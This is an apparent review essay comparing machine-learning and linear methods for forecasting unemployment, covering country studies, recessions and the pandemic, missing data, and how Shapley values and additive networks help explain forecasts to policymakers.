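Gogas, Papadimitriou and Sofianos (2022), in *Forecasting unemployment in the euro area with machine learning*, predicted only the direction of euro-area unemployment, using 36 predictors and monthly data from April 1998 to September 2019. A random forest was right 85.4% of the time out of sample, ahead of a penalised logistic regression, the usual linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. They did not test a neural network. The 85.4% is hard to judge without the score for simply repeating last month's direction, which would also have been right much of the time because euro-area unemployment tends to rise or fall for years at a time.

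*Forecasting the Unemployment of Med Counties using Time Series and Neural Network* (Katris, 2019) compared neural networks with FARIMA models in nine Mediterranean countries. FARIMA is a version of ARIMA in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly. In 2020 Katris extended the comparison to other parts of Europe and found that no single method was best for all countries and forecast horizons.

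The best result for neural networks is from Russia. Dzhunkeev (2022), in *Forecasting Unemployment in Russia Using Machine Learning Methods*, forecast one month ahead and allowed for data revisions. Recurrent networks had an average error of 0.12 percentage points, 65% less than that of a structural model of unemployment. Gradient boosting was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.14. The structural model's error was therefore about a third of a point, which is large for a one-month forecast and made it an easy benchmark to beat.

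### Does the type of country matter?

For three of the single-country tests, the published rates are enough to work out the error of repeating the previous month's or quarter's figure:

| | Data | Test | Published winner | Winner's MAE | No-change MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 106 quarters | 4 quarters | Random forest | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| South Africa | 71 quarters | 14 quarters | LSTM | 0.73 | 0.63 |
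| United Kingdom | 326 months | 66 months | XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.09 |

These results show no pattern by length of series. The LSTM was more accurate in South Africa, which has the shortest series, but the model it was compared with was probably forecasting much further ahead, so the result is only weak evidence that networks can do without long histories.

Volatility doesn't explain the results either. South Africa's unemployment rate moved most and Britain's least, but in both countries the model reported as best was less accurate than the no-change forecast. Volatility and the level of unemployment both make percentage errors misleading. The South African LSTM's error was 2.2% of the unemployment rate and the Sri Lankan random forest's was 3.0%, but in percentage points the LSTM's error was more than five times as large.

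Quarterly data leave fewer observations to learn from, and in poorer countries those observations may also be less reliable. Sri Lanka publishes its rate 12 to 14 weeks after the quarter ends, so a forecaster often has to estimate a quarter that is already over. Its statistics office ran only one survey in 2005, after the tsunami, and Gunawardhana used that figure for all four quarters. For quarters with no survey in 2001, 2011 and 2012, Gunawardhana used averages of other quarters. A model trained on this series therefore learns from some changes and flat periods that result from how the gaps were filled.

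A large informal sector could matter more than any of this. Where few people can live on unemployment benefits, those who lose a job often take casual work and still count as employed. Unemployment then rises less in a recession, so predictors such as output should help less. In Gunawardhana's data, the correlation between unemployment and output growth is only 0.03, but this is weak evidence because Okun's law relates output growth to the change in unemployment, not its level. None of these studies compares countries with large and small informal sectors, so they don't show whether the size of the sector affects the choice of method.

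A claim that one method is best for a country therefore usually means that it beat the other methods the researchers tried in one short test. To show that the country matters, researchers would have to run the same models, with the same inputs and horizon, in many countries. Barnichon and Garda came closest with their flow model. Its gains were larger in Europe, which they had reason to expect because job turnover is slower there.

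## Recessions, the pandemic and other breaks in the data

A nonlinear model should help most when unemployment changes direction. During a long expansion, the rate drifts down slowly in a way that a straight line describes well. At the start of a recession, firms that had been cutting overtime begin to cut jobs while banks lend less, so a given fall in production can come with a much larger rise in unemployment than a linear model would predict.

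Forecasting models have few recessions to learn from, and those recessions differ from one another. The US recession of 1981–82 followed very high interest rates, the 2001 recession followed a fall in share prices, and the 2007–09 recession followed a collapse in housing and credit.

### Accuracy before and after September 2008

In their Bank of England paper, Buckmann and Joseph split their test of year-ahead US forecasts into three periods. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

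| | Jan 1990 – Dec 1999 | Jan 2000 – Aug 2008 | Sept 2008 – Nov 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
| Neural network | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.762 |
| AR1 | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.497 | 0.481 | 0.886 |

The last period accounts for 93% of the network's overall lead over ridge regression, after weighting each period by its number of months. In the middle period, which includes the 2001 recession, the network was less accurate than ridge regression and tied with the AR1. The evidence for the network therefore comes almost entirely from one recession and the recovery from it.

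The recovery may affect the results for the last period more than the recession does, because unemployment peaked in October 2009 and was falling for most of the period's 135 months. Buckmann and Joseph don't report separate scores for the recession, but they chart the errors of gradient boosting, ridge regression and the AR1. All three underestimated the rise in unemployment and then overestimated unemployment during the recovery. Gradient boosting was the least biased in both phases and forecast the rise earlier than the other two.

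After the crisis, ridge regression predicted that one rise in unemployment would be followed by another, while the network and the other nonlinear models predicted that a further rise was less likely after a very large increase than after a medium one. Part of the network's advantage may therefore have come from forecasting the end of the recession better, rather than its start.

Buckmann and Joseph also tried giving gradient boosting an indicator of whether the economy was in recession at the time of the forecast. This reduced the model's error only from 0.559 to 0.554 points, which suggests that the other predictors already contained most of this information. Forecasters couldn't have relied on even that small gain, because the official US dating committee usually announces a recession months after it has begun.

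### Who saw the turn first

A forecast can have a small average error and still turn late. Cook and Smalter Hall compared when their encoder-decoder network and the SPF turned around the 2007–09 recession. After light smoothing, actual unemployment was lowest in the first quarter of 2007 and highest in the first quarter of 2010. The table gives the quarters for which each set of forecasts was lowest and highest:

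| Horizon | Lowest, SPF | Lowest, network | Highest, SPF | Highest, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Q3 2007 | Q1 2007 | Q1 2010 | Q4 2009 |
| 6 months | Q3 2007 | Q2 2007 | Q2 2010 | Q4 2009 |
| 9 months | Q2 2008 | Q3 2007 | Q3 2010 | Q1 2010 |
| 12 months | Q3 2008 | Q1 2008 | Q4 2010 | Q2 2010 |

The network's forecasts turned one to three quarters before the SPF's at the low and one or two quarters before them at the peak. At the low, though, its 12-month forecasts gave no more warning of the downturn than a no-change forecast, which follows the actual rate with a delay equal to the horizon and so would also have been lowest in the first quarter of 2008. The network did much better at the peak, where its 12-month forecasts turned one quarter late and a no-change forecast would have turned four quarters late.

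The date of the low is uncertain because the monthly rate stayed between 4.4% and 4.6% from October 2006 to June 2007. The comparison also covers only one recession and doesn't include an autoregression.

Smalter Hall (2018), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Macroeconomic Forecasting*, tested a linear model instead. The elastic net is a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties, and here it used 138 series from FRED-MD. The test ran from July 1988 to April 2017 and included Blue Chip, a monthly survey of professional forecasters. These are the average distances between forecast and actual turning points, in months:

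| Horizon | Random walk | Autoregression | Blue Chip | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 8.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 6.4 |

The elastic net also had the smallest average error at 12 months, 0.58 percentage points compared with 0.65 for Blue Chip and 0.82 for the autoregression. Its largest coefficients were on housing, manufacturing and interest rates, which tend to move before unemployment. A penalised linear model with such predictors can evidently detect turning points early without nonlinearity. Smalter Hall did not test a neural network on the same data.

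Every average in the full table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each one covers only five turning points. The random walk's average delay of 6.2 months at a three-month horizon is also odd, because a no-change forecast should turn three months late. If the benchmark forecasts started from older data than the elastic net's, that would explain some of the extra delay and part of the elastic net's lead over the autoregression.

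### Forecasting the risk of a sharp rise

The most likely change in unemployment next month is close to zero both in a healthy economy and in one about to enter a recession, but a large rise is more likely in the second. Quantile regression forecasts this risk directly by predicting a chosen percentile of the possible outcomes, such as the 95th.

The model can be a line or a network. Only the loss function changes. For a percentile τ, written as a fraction, it is

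τ × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome) if it is below

Suppose the forecast of the 95th percentile is a rise of 0.3 points. If unemployment rises by 0.5, the loss is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If it rises by 0.1, the loss is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit in months when the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per unit in the others. These changes cancel out when the outcome is above the forecast in 5% of months, so minimising this loss gives the 95th percentile.

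Chi and colleagues applied this method to the US unemployment rate one month ahead. The table shows how much each model reduced the loss from 2000 to 2024 compared with a constant forecast, at the complexity that had worked best from 1980 to 1999:

| Percentile of the change in unemployment | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 7% | 0% |
| 25th | 2% | 2% |
| 50th | 7% | 5% |
| 75th | 12% | 12% |
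| 90th | 22% | 25% |
| 95th | 28% | 17% |

The predictors contain much more information about large rises in unemployment than about large falls. In the charts, the upper percentiles of the forecast climb when the economy weakens, while the lower ones barely move. A finance ministry could use such a forecast to decide how much to set aside for unemployment benefits, even when the median forecast shows no change.

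The linear model captured this asymmetry as well as the network did. Each percentile has its own regression, so a fall in production can raise the 95th percentile a lot and the 5th hardly at all. The network's weaker result at the 95th percentile is mostly due to chance in tuning. Two levels of complexity performed almost equally well in the earlier period, and the one not chosen would have reduced the network's loss by 29%. Only the gains at the 95th percentile are about twice their standard errors.

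These scores are probably of little use for judging forecasts during the pandemic. The constant forecast's loss at the 95th percentile was lower from 2000 to 2024 than from 1980 to 1999, but counting the jump of April 2020 in full would have roughly doubled the later figure. The scores therefore seem to omit or cap the most extreme months.

### Forecasts beyond the training data

When inputs are more extreme than any in the training data, the form of the model largely decides the forecast. Here are three invented models that forecast the 12-month change in unemployment from the percentage fall in industrial production:

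Line: 0.5 × fall

ReLU network: 0.75 × max(0, fall − 1)

Tanh network: 2.8 × tanh(fall/5)

| Fall in production | Line | ReLU network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 3% | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 13% | +6.5 | +9.0 | +2.8 |

US industrial production fell by about 13% in April 2020. If the training data contained no fall larger than 3%, they would give little reason to prefer one model over another for a fall that size. Beyond 3%, the line and the ReLU network continue at their last slopes, while the tanh network levels off. A random forest's forecast would stay near +1.5, because it averages past outcomes and so can't exceed the largest of them.

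All of these forecasts would have been badly wrong. Unemployment was 14.8% in April 2020 and 6.1% a year later. The tanh network would have missed by 11.5 points and the ReLU network by 17.7. The tanh network does best only because its forecasts have a ceiling. About 18 million of the 23 million unemployed were on temporary layoff, so a person reading the jobs report could have expected many of them to return to work soon. A model trained on ordinary recessions had no comparable case in its training data.

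Weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose from about 0.2 million in early March 2020 to around 6 million at the end of the month, compared with a previous record of about 0.7 million. An accurate forecast of the unemployment rate for April needed to be far outside the historical range. A linear regression with claims as a predictor could have produced one, while a model with a ceiling on its forecasts would have been at a disadvantage.

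A constantly refitted model can still forecast poorly during recessions. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) updated a linear model of US unemployment with each new observation from January 2000 to May 2025. Its forecasts stayed close to the actual rate except in periods beginning in 2009 and early 2020. An automatic check for outliers caught the pandemic errors but missed the underestimation that had built up since 2008.

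### One shock, two British series

Britain is a useful test case because the pandemic affected hours worked and the unemployment rate very differently. Hours worked collapsed in spring 2020, but the unemployment rate had risen by only about one percentage point by September because the government paid most of the wages of furloughed workers, who still counted as employed. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) forecasts both series one to three months ahead, using more than 100 British and American predictors.

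Four "macroeconomic random forests" were the only models to beat an autoregression at forecasting hours worked one month ahead from 2008 to 2020. These models fit a small linear regression in each branch of a tree, so they can extrapolate linearly while their weights change with the state of the economy. Their mean squared errors were 21% to 30% lower than the autoregression's. A ReLU network was the most accurate model for hours before the pandemic, but over the whole period its error was 4% higher than the autoregression's. Ridge regression's error was 66% higher.

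The network could extrapolate in principle, but its forecasts did not extend the shock into later periods. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues think the likely reason is that the network had no explicit linear part. A forecaster can add one by connecting the inputs directly to the output, so that the hidden units only have to learn the nonlinear part.

For unemployment, extrapolating was the wrong thing to do. These are the mean squared errors of forecasts three months ahead, divided by the autoregression's:

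| | 2008–2020 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with moving averages | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| Lasso | 1.98 | 3.36 |

The moving averages in the first row cover recent months of each predictor, and the forest can use them alongside the monthly values. Both the network and ridge regression beat the autoregression over the full period, but neither did when the test excluded the financial crisis and its immediate aftermath.

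The training data started in 1998, so in 2020 they contained only one recession, in 2008–09. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues show how this led to forecast errors. One version of ridge regression forecast a collapse in employment that did not happen, and most models with many predictors forecast a fall in house prices because economic activity and house prices had fallen together in 2008. An economist who knew about the furlough scheme could have corrected the unemployment forecast by hand.

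### What to do with the pandemic months

For a forecast made in 2026, the pandemic months matter mainly as training data. The unemployment rate rose by 10.4 points in April 2020. Because OLS minimizes squared errors, a miss of that size counts as much as 10,816 misses of 0.1 points. A few pandemic months can therefore determine the coefficients used to forecast all other months.

The simplest treatment is to drop those months. Cascaldi-Garcia reports in *Pandemic Priors* that Schorfheide and Song recommended excluding March to June 2020, after finding that without those months, later forecasts were about as good as those made before the pandemic. If both the outcome and one of the predictors are 12-month changes in unemployment, excluding these four months means removing twelve rows of data, because each month appears in three rows.

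*How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) found that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but not for forecasting, because it can understate uncertainty. If monthly errors normally have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, a rise of 10.4 points is about 50 standard deviations from the average, and a model fitted without 2020 gives it almost no probability.

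Their alternative keeps the months but lets the shocks be larger. The model minimises

Σ(error / s)²

where s is 1 in normal months and larger during the pandemic. If s is 10 in April 2020, the month gets a hundredth of the usual weight. The data determine s, which fades gradually after the first months, so forecasts made later in 2020 still have wider ranges than usual. The method remains in use, and *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) adapts it to quarterly data.

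Dummy variables are another option. A dummy for April 2020 is a predictor that equals one in that month and zero in all others. OLS sets its coefficient to fit April exactly, so April's outcome no longer affects the other coefficients. *Pandemic Priors* puts a penalty on the dummies so that the model keeps some of the information. In the simplest case, with an error of e before adding the dummy and a dummy coefficient of δ, the model minimises

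(e − δ)² + ν × δ²

The best δ is e/(1 + ν), which leaves a loss of e² × ν/(1 + ν). A penalty ν of 0.1 therefore gives the month 9% of its normal weight, and a penalty of zero gives it none. In Cascaldi-Garcia's application, the best setting removed most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) replaces the dummies with a variable that tracks the pandemic. In a small model of unemployment and industrial production, the estimated effects of an unemployment shock were similar whether or not the model allowed the economy to affect the pandemic variable. A forecaster who uses this approach during a pandemic must also forecast the pandemic.

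Capping extreme inputs differs in that it also changes the forecast. With a 3% cap in the invented example, all three models forecast a 1.5-point rise in unemployment after a 13% fall in production. The cap prevents absurd forecasts, but it also prevents the models from forecasting an unprecedented rise. Buckmann and Joseph found that capping lowered the network's error only from 0.60 to 0.59 points, in a test that ended before the pandemic.

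A forecaster can also change the loss function from squared to absolute errors. The 10.4-point miss in April 2020 then counts as much as 104 misses of 0.1 points, instead of 10,816 with squared errors. Chi and colleagues show in a chart that least-squares forecasts of US unemployment became erratic after the pandemic began, while median forecasts stayed plausible.

Down-weighting the pandemic months is the most sensible default for both methods, since it limits their influence while keeping them in the data. The same weights work in a network's training loss. A dummy variable is less reliable in a network, because the penalty on the network's parameters can stop the dummy from fully absorbing the month. However, the evidence for down-weighting comes from linear vector autoregressions, so it is unclear whether the choice of treatment would change how networks rank against regressions.

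### The missing rate for October 2025

The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 stopped the household survey for that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect the answers afterwards, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025. The initial estimates were 4.4% for September and 4.6% for November.

The missing October 2025 rate removes two monthly changes, September to October and October to November. An autoregression with 12 lags of the monthly change then has 14 incomplete rows, and December 2026 is the next month it can forecast from a full set of lags. A network with 36 past months as inputs, like Cook and Smalter Hall's, has a gap in its inputs until late 2028. Neither model can calculate a forecast with a blank input, so the forecaster has to fill the gap rather than just drop the incomplete rows.

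An autoregression can fill in the missing October value with its own forecast. A forecaster with many series can do better, because employers' payroll figures and benefit claims are available for October. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues filled the gaps in their British data with a factor model. They first replaced each missing value with the average of its series, then calculated the factors and replaced those averages with the values the factors implied.

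Filling in the missing October value with a single best guess suits a linear regression better than a neural network. Suppose the October change was equally likely to have been 0 or +0.2 points. A linear model gives the same forecast whether the forecaster enters the average, +0.1, or runs the model on both values and averages the forecasts. In a network, the two methods can give different results. For example, a hidden unit that computes max(0, change − 0.1) outputs 0 for the average change, but its outputs for the two possible changes average 0.05. A forecaster using a network should therefore run it on several plausible October values and average the forecasts. A recurrent network could instead skip October and carry its state forward, but it would then treat September and November as consecutive months.

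A natural estimate for the missing October 2025 rate is 4.5%, halfway between the September and November rates. Using it is harmless in a forecast made today, but in a test of past forecasts it leaks later data into the model's inputs. If a model forecasts the November 2025 rate from an October rate of 4.5%, its inputs already include half of the rise from September to November.

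## Explaining a forecast to policymakers

A finance minister told that unemployment will rise from 4.5% to 5.0% will want to know what is causing the rise, why last month's forecast was lower, how wrong the new forecast could be and whether a different policy would change it. Central banks also have to explain their forecasts to the public. The Czech National Bank's *CNB's Forecasting and Policy Analyses System* treats a coherent and transparent account of the forecast as a requirement of inflation targeting, because the public needs to see how interest rate decisions fit the outlook.

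Buckmann and Joseph give two more reasons to explain a model. Policymakers usually see forecasts from several models and have to reconcile them. A model may also rely on a chance pattern in the data, and someone who understands the model is more likely to notice this.

A forecaster can judge how far off a forecast could be without understanding how the model works. The size of past errors gives a range, and quantile regression forecasts one directly. Both approaches work for regressions and networks. Some models make the minister's other questions much easier to answer.

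### Reading a regression

In a linear regression, each predictor's contribution to the forecast is

contribution = coefficient × (current value − average value)

The earlier example forecast the 12-month change in unemployment as 0.1 − 0.2 × production growth − 0.02 × the share price change. Suppose production grows by 0.5% on average and share prices by 2%. The forecast at those averages is −0.04 points, which serves as the baseline. If production then falls by 1% and share prices by 10%, the contributions are

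Production: −0.2 × (−1 − 0.5) = +0.30

Share prices: −0.02 × (−10 − 2) = +0.24

Adding these contributions to the baseline gives the forecast of +0.5 points. Each predictor would contribute +0.2 points if the baseline were zero growth instead of average growth, so an explanation should always state the baseline.

A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to explain why a forecast changed. Suppose last month's data showed a fall in production of only 0.5%, and the fall in share prices was the same as in this month's data. Last month's forecast was then +0.4 points, and the larger fall in production accounts for the whole increase to +0.5. If the forecaster also re-estimates the equation, and the coefficient on production changes from −0.2 to −0.25, the new forecast is +0.55. Of the 0.15-point increase, 0.10 comes from the new data and 0.05 from the new coefficient.

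The forecast also depends on the latest unemployment rate. If that rate has risen from 4.5% to 4.6%, the forecast for next year's rate rises by 0.1 percentage points even if the predicted change is the same. A 12-month forecast made from October's data is for the following October, so repeating it with November's data gives a forecast for the following November. To update a direct forecast for the original October, the forecaster needs a separate 11-month equation.

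### Where coefficients mislead

This reading works best when the predictors are few and distinct. Suppose a forecaster uses both factory employment and factory hours, which move almost exactly together and grow by zero on average. Here are three invented equations, leaving out the constant:

A: −0.4 × employment

B: −0.2 × employment − 0.2 × hours

C: −1.0 × employment + 0.6 × hours

When both series fall by 1%, the equations give the same forecast but different explanations:

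| | Employment | Hours | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| C | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

Lasso tends to produce an equation like A and ridge one like B, while OLS can easily produce C. A minister who relied on C would conclude that shorter hours were holding unemployment down. Past data provide little evidence of which equation is right, because the two series have almost always moved together.

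Factors avoid this problem by combining such series, but they are harder to describe. In Buckmann and Joseph's data, the first factor mostly reflects labour market and output series, and the second mostly interest and exchange rates. Many other series have substantial weights in both, and the two factors together account for only a third of the variation in the 97 series. "The first factor added 0.3 points" is therefore not much of an explanation. The forecaster can convert it into contributions from the original series, since the coefficient on series i is

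γ₁w₁ᵢ + γ₂w₂ᵢ

where the γ's are the factors' coefficients and the w's are the series' weights in them. But this gives 97 small contributions instead of two vague ones.

A long list of contributions is hard to use even when each one is correct. Buckmann and Joseph cite a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who found that people expect an explanation to name a few causes rather than all of them. They also cite Zachary Lipton's 2016 argument that a linear model with many inputs is not necessarily easier to understand than a compact neural network with few.

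### Shapley values

A neural network has no single coefficient for each predictor, because the effect of one predictor can depend on the others. Suppose a network predicts that unemployment will rise by 0.3 percentage points from a fall in production alone, 0.2 from a fall in share prices alone and 0.9 from both. The separate effects add up to 0.5, so the forecaster has to decide how to divide the other 0.4 between the two predictors.

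Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953 for players who earn a joint payoff in a cooperative game. His method adds the players in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With predictors as the players and the forecast as the payoff, the calculation is:

| | Production adds | Share prices add |
|---|---|---|
| Production first | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share prices first | 0.7 | 0.2 |
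| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 0.9 points, with the joint effect of 0.4 split equally between the two predictors. For n predictors, the Shapley value of predictor k is

φₖ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and k) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of predictors that excludes k. S contains s predictors, and v(S) is the forecast from those predictors alone, minus the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before k. With three predictors, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one predictor and 1/3 for the set with two.

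A trained network can't run with a predictor missing, so to find the forecast "from production alone", the computer keeps today's production figure, fills in share prices from many past months in turn and averages the resulting forecasts. The past months are called the background data, and the model's average forecast for those months is the baseline. In a linear regression, this procedure gives the same contributions as the formula in the previous example, so a forecaster can present both types of model in the same way.

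According to Buckmann and Joseph, Shapley values are the only method of this kind with three useful properties. The values add up to the forecast, a predictor that the model does not use gets zero, and a predictor gets more credit in a model where it matters more.

The number of possible sets of predictors doubles with each extra predictor, from 1,024 for ten predictors to more than 10²⁹ for 97, so the computer usually evaluates only a sample of them. Buckmann and Joseph found that 100 sets were enough for accurate values in their ten-predictor models. Even with their standard setting of 2,000 sets, explaining all 359 monthly forecasts took about one minute for gradient boosting and eight minutes for support vector regression.

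A simpler method, permutation importance, shuffles one predictor's values across months and measures how much the forecast errors grow. Calculating those errors requires the actual unemployment rates, so the method can't explain a forecast for next year. It also understates the importance of a predictor when another one contains similar information.

### Checking the credits against outcomes

Shapley values show which predictors moved a forecast, but not whether the model was right to use them. A Shapley regression tests this by regressing the actual outcomes on the Shapley values:

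outcome(t) = b + β₁φ₁(t) + β₂φ₂(t) + … + βₙφₙ(t) + error

If β is 1, the model gave the predictor the right amount of influence on average. A value above 1 means the predictor had too little influence, and a value between 0 and 1 means it had too much. If β is negative, the predictor tended to push the forecast in the wrong direction. The significance test therefore checks whether β is greater than zero.

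Buckmann and Joseph report this regression for gradient boosting and ridge regression, but not for their neural network. The shares below are each predictor's average share of the absolute Shapley values from 1990 to 2019:

| | Boosting, share | Boosting, β | Ridge, share | Ridge, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 21.7% | 1.1 | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Share prices | 19.1% | 0.9 | 31.7% | 0.9 |
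| Consumption | 17.7% | 1.1 | 17.3% | 1.0 |
| Past change in unemployment | 17.5% | 1.4 | 3.1% | 9.8 |
| Business loans | 6.6% | 3.1 | 3.5% | 5.6 |
| Treasury bill rate | 6.2% | 4.3 | 4.2% | −6.8 |
| Personal income | 4.0% | −0.4 | 13.8% | −0.7 |

The oil price, consumer prices and the money supply had small shares in both models, and none of them was significant.

For gradient boosting, the four predictors with the largest shares have a β fairly close to 1. In ridge regression, personal income has the fourth-largest share, but it tended to push the forecasts the wrong way. Anyone explaining those forecasts from the shares alone would have named income as an important driver of unemployment. Past unemployment also had about a tenth of the influence on the ridge forecasts that would have fitted the outcomes best, because the model's estimates showed no link between past and future changes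 in unemployment until the financial crisis.

Six predictors were significant for gradient boosting and five for ridge regression. Buckmann and Joseph don't say whether the p-values allow for the overlap between 12-month forecasts. If the p-values don't allow for it, the evidence for the weaker predictors is probably overstated.

### What the models learned about US unemployment

Plotting a predictor's Shapley values against its own values shows the shape of the relationship a model has learned. Buckmann and Joseph drew these charts for five predictors, using models trained on the whole history. One chart shows the bend described earlier in the effect of share prices.

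The curve for past unemployment has a hump. A very large rise over the past year increases the forecast less than a moderate rise does, or even lowers it. Months in recessions make up much of the downward slope, which suggests that a very large rise serves in the models as a sign that the recession is well advanced. To check this, Buckmann and Joseph used the version of gradient boosting with a recession indicator and separated the effect of past unemployment on its own from its joint effect with the indicator. The hump remained, and in recessions large past rises lowered the forecast further.

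Very low and very high readings for business loans both raised the forecast. A straight line can't represent this curve or the hump, so ridge regression gave both predictors smaller shares than gradient boosting did.

All four nonlinear methods found nearly the same shapes for these predictors, as they did for share prices, though they all relied on the same few recessions. Gradient boosting also found a similar hump whether its training data ended before 2000, before the financial crisis or after it.

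Explanations of individual forecasts are less reliable. Across ten gradient boosting models that differed only in their random seed, the curves and average shares hardly changed, but the Shapley values for single months could differ substantially. Policymakers usually ask about a single forecast, so forecasters should average both the forecasts and their Shapley values over several seeds.

Agreement between methods also fell when Buckmann and Joseph used all 97 predictors. The shares from the network and from support vector regression still had a correlation of 0.93, but those from the random forest had correlations of only about 0.7 with the other two. The curves for individual predictors no longer matched well. No short list of predictors could summarise the forecasts either:

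| | Share of the ten largest predictors | Predictors needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 41% | 39 |
| Neural network | 34% | 47 |
| Support vector regression | 32% | 53 |

A briefing that named the network's ten most important predictors would leave out two-thirds of what moved its forecasts.

Using factors hid some of the curves' shapes. When Buckmann and Joseph trained a random forest on the first two factors, all the series with large weights in the same factor had similar curves. None of the 97 series had a curve with a hump, including past unemployment.

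### Do the explanations describe the economy?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) quote her view that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself.

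In the earlier example, a minister who hears that falling share prices contributed 0.4 of the 0.9 points might expect the forecast to drop to 0.5 if share prices recovered. It would actually drop to 0.3, the forecast from production alone. The Shapley value is correct as an average over the orders in which variables can be added, but it doesn't measure how much the forecast would change if only share prices recovered.

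Forecasters can respond by reporting the joint effect separately, as 0.3 from production, 0.2 from share prices and 0.4 from the two together. Buckmann and Joseph used a method of this kind for past unemployment and recessions. It works for a few predictors, but ten predictors have 45 pairs, each with a possible joint effect to report. Buckmann and Potjagailo also point out that economists want to understand what drives the economy in general, which requires studying many Shapley values and joint effects at once. They cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misunderstood or misused such explanations and were more accurate with simple additive models.

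Correlated predictors cause a different problem for Shapley values. To isolate the effect of factory employment, the computer combines today's employment with hours from other months. The network may therefore have to forecast from a combination that has never occurred, such as employment collapsing while hours rise. That forecast is an extrapolation, but it still affects the Shapley values. Even without extrapolation, the Shapley values for equations A, B and C would differ exactly as their coefficients do.

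To calculate Shapley values, forecasters can fill in the hours worked that usually go with the current employment figure. But this can give credit to an unused predictor merely because it is correlated with one the model uses. Buckmann and Joseph tried a version of this method on their tree-based models and the Shapley values barely changed, but they warn that this might not hold for neural networks.

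Another remedy is to treat similar series as one group. If employment and hours both fall by 1%, the group contributes +0.4 in all three equations, so the disagreement disappears. Montes-Galdón (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, used this approach in *Deep-π* for a neural network that estimates trend inflation in the United States from 122 indicators in nine groups. Employment contributed most to the rise in current trend inflation after the pandemic, accounting for 41% to 52% of it, depending on the network's design.

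Some explanations still differed after grouping. Montes-Galdón also estimated a forward-looking trend, the one that best predicts inflation over the next year. One network design attributed most of the trend's rise to real activity and employment, and the other attributed it mainly to the surge in money and credit in 2020. Neither design forecast significantly better than the other, so accuracy couldn't be used to choose between the explanations. Montes-Galdón treats this difference as model uncertainty, and a forecaster should present it to a policymaker the same way.

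These results concern inflation, but the same thing could happen with unemployment. Shapley values are good evidence of what a model uses, but they are evidence about the economy only to the extent that different, accurate models agree, as they did for Buckmann and Joseph's ten predictors.

### Networks that people can read

A model can also be readable from the start. An additive model fits a separate curve to each predictor and adds the results:

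forecast = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A chart of f₁ shows everything the model has learned about x₁. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The small ReLU network in the earlier example is also additive because each hidden unit uses only one predictor, so a 3% fall in production adds 1.5 points to the forecast whatever happens to share prices.

An additive model can't represent joint effects. If production alone gives 0.3 points and share prices alone give 0.2, both together must give 0.5, not 0.9. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a compromise in which the forecaster sorts the predictors into blocks with an economic meaning. Predictors can interact within a block but not across blocks:

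forecast = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + … + fₘ(block m)

Goulet Coulombe's Hemisphere Neural Network is an example. It forecasts US inflation with a separate sub-network, or hemisphere, for each part of a Phillips curve:

- long-run inflation expectations, which it represents with a time trend
- short-run expectations, from surveys and past prices
- real activity, from labour market, production and national accounts data
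- energy and commodity prices

Each hemisphere has five hidden layers and outputs a single number, and the forecast is the sum of these numbers. An economist can therefore see how much of the forecast comes from real activity, but the calculation inside the real-activity hemisphere is as opaque as in any other deep network.

In a further version, Goulet Coulombe splits the contribution of real activity into an output gap and a slope, which measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap. Doubling the slope and halving the gap would give the same forecast, so the model separates them by requiring the slope to change slowly while letting the gap move with the business cycle. Buckmann and Potjagailo report that the model was competitive with a linear Phillips curve and a random forest, and beat all its benchmarks after 2020.

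Dividing a network's inputs into separate blocks doesn't have to make its forecasts worse. In 2021, Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni forecast US Treasury bond returns with a network that kept groups of economic series apart until the last step. It did at least as well as a network that let all the series interact.

For unemployment, the forecaster would have to choose the blocks carefully. Putting production in one block and credit in another would be natural, but the model then could not capture how falling demand and tight credit might make each other worse. Capturing such interactions is one of the main reasons to try a neural network.

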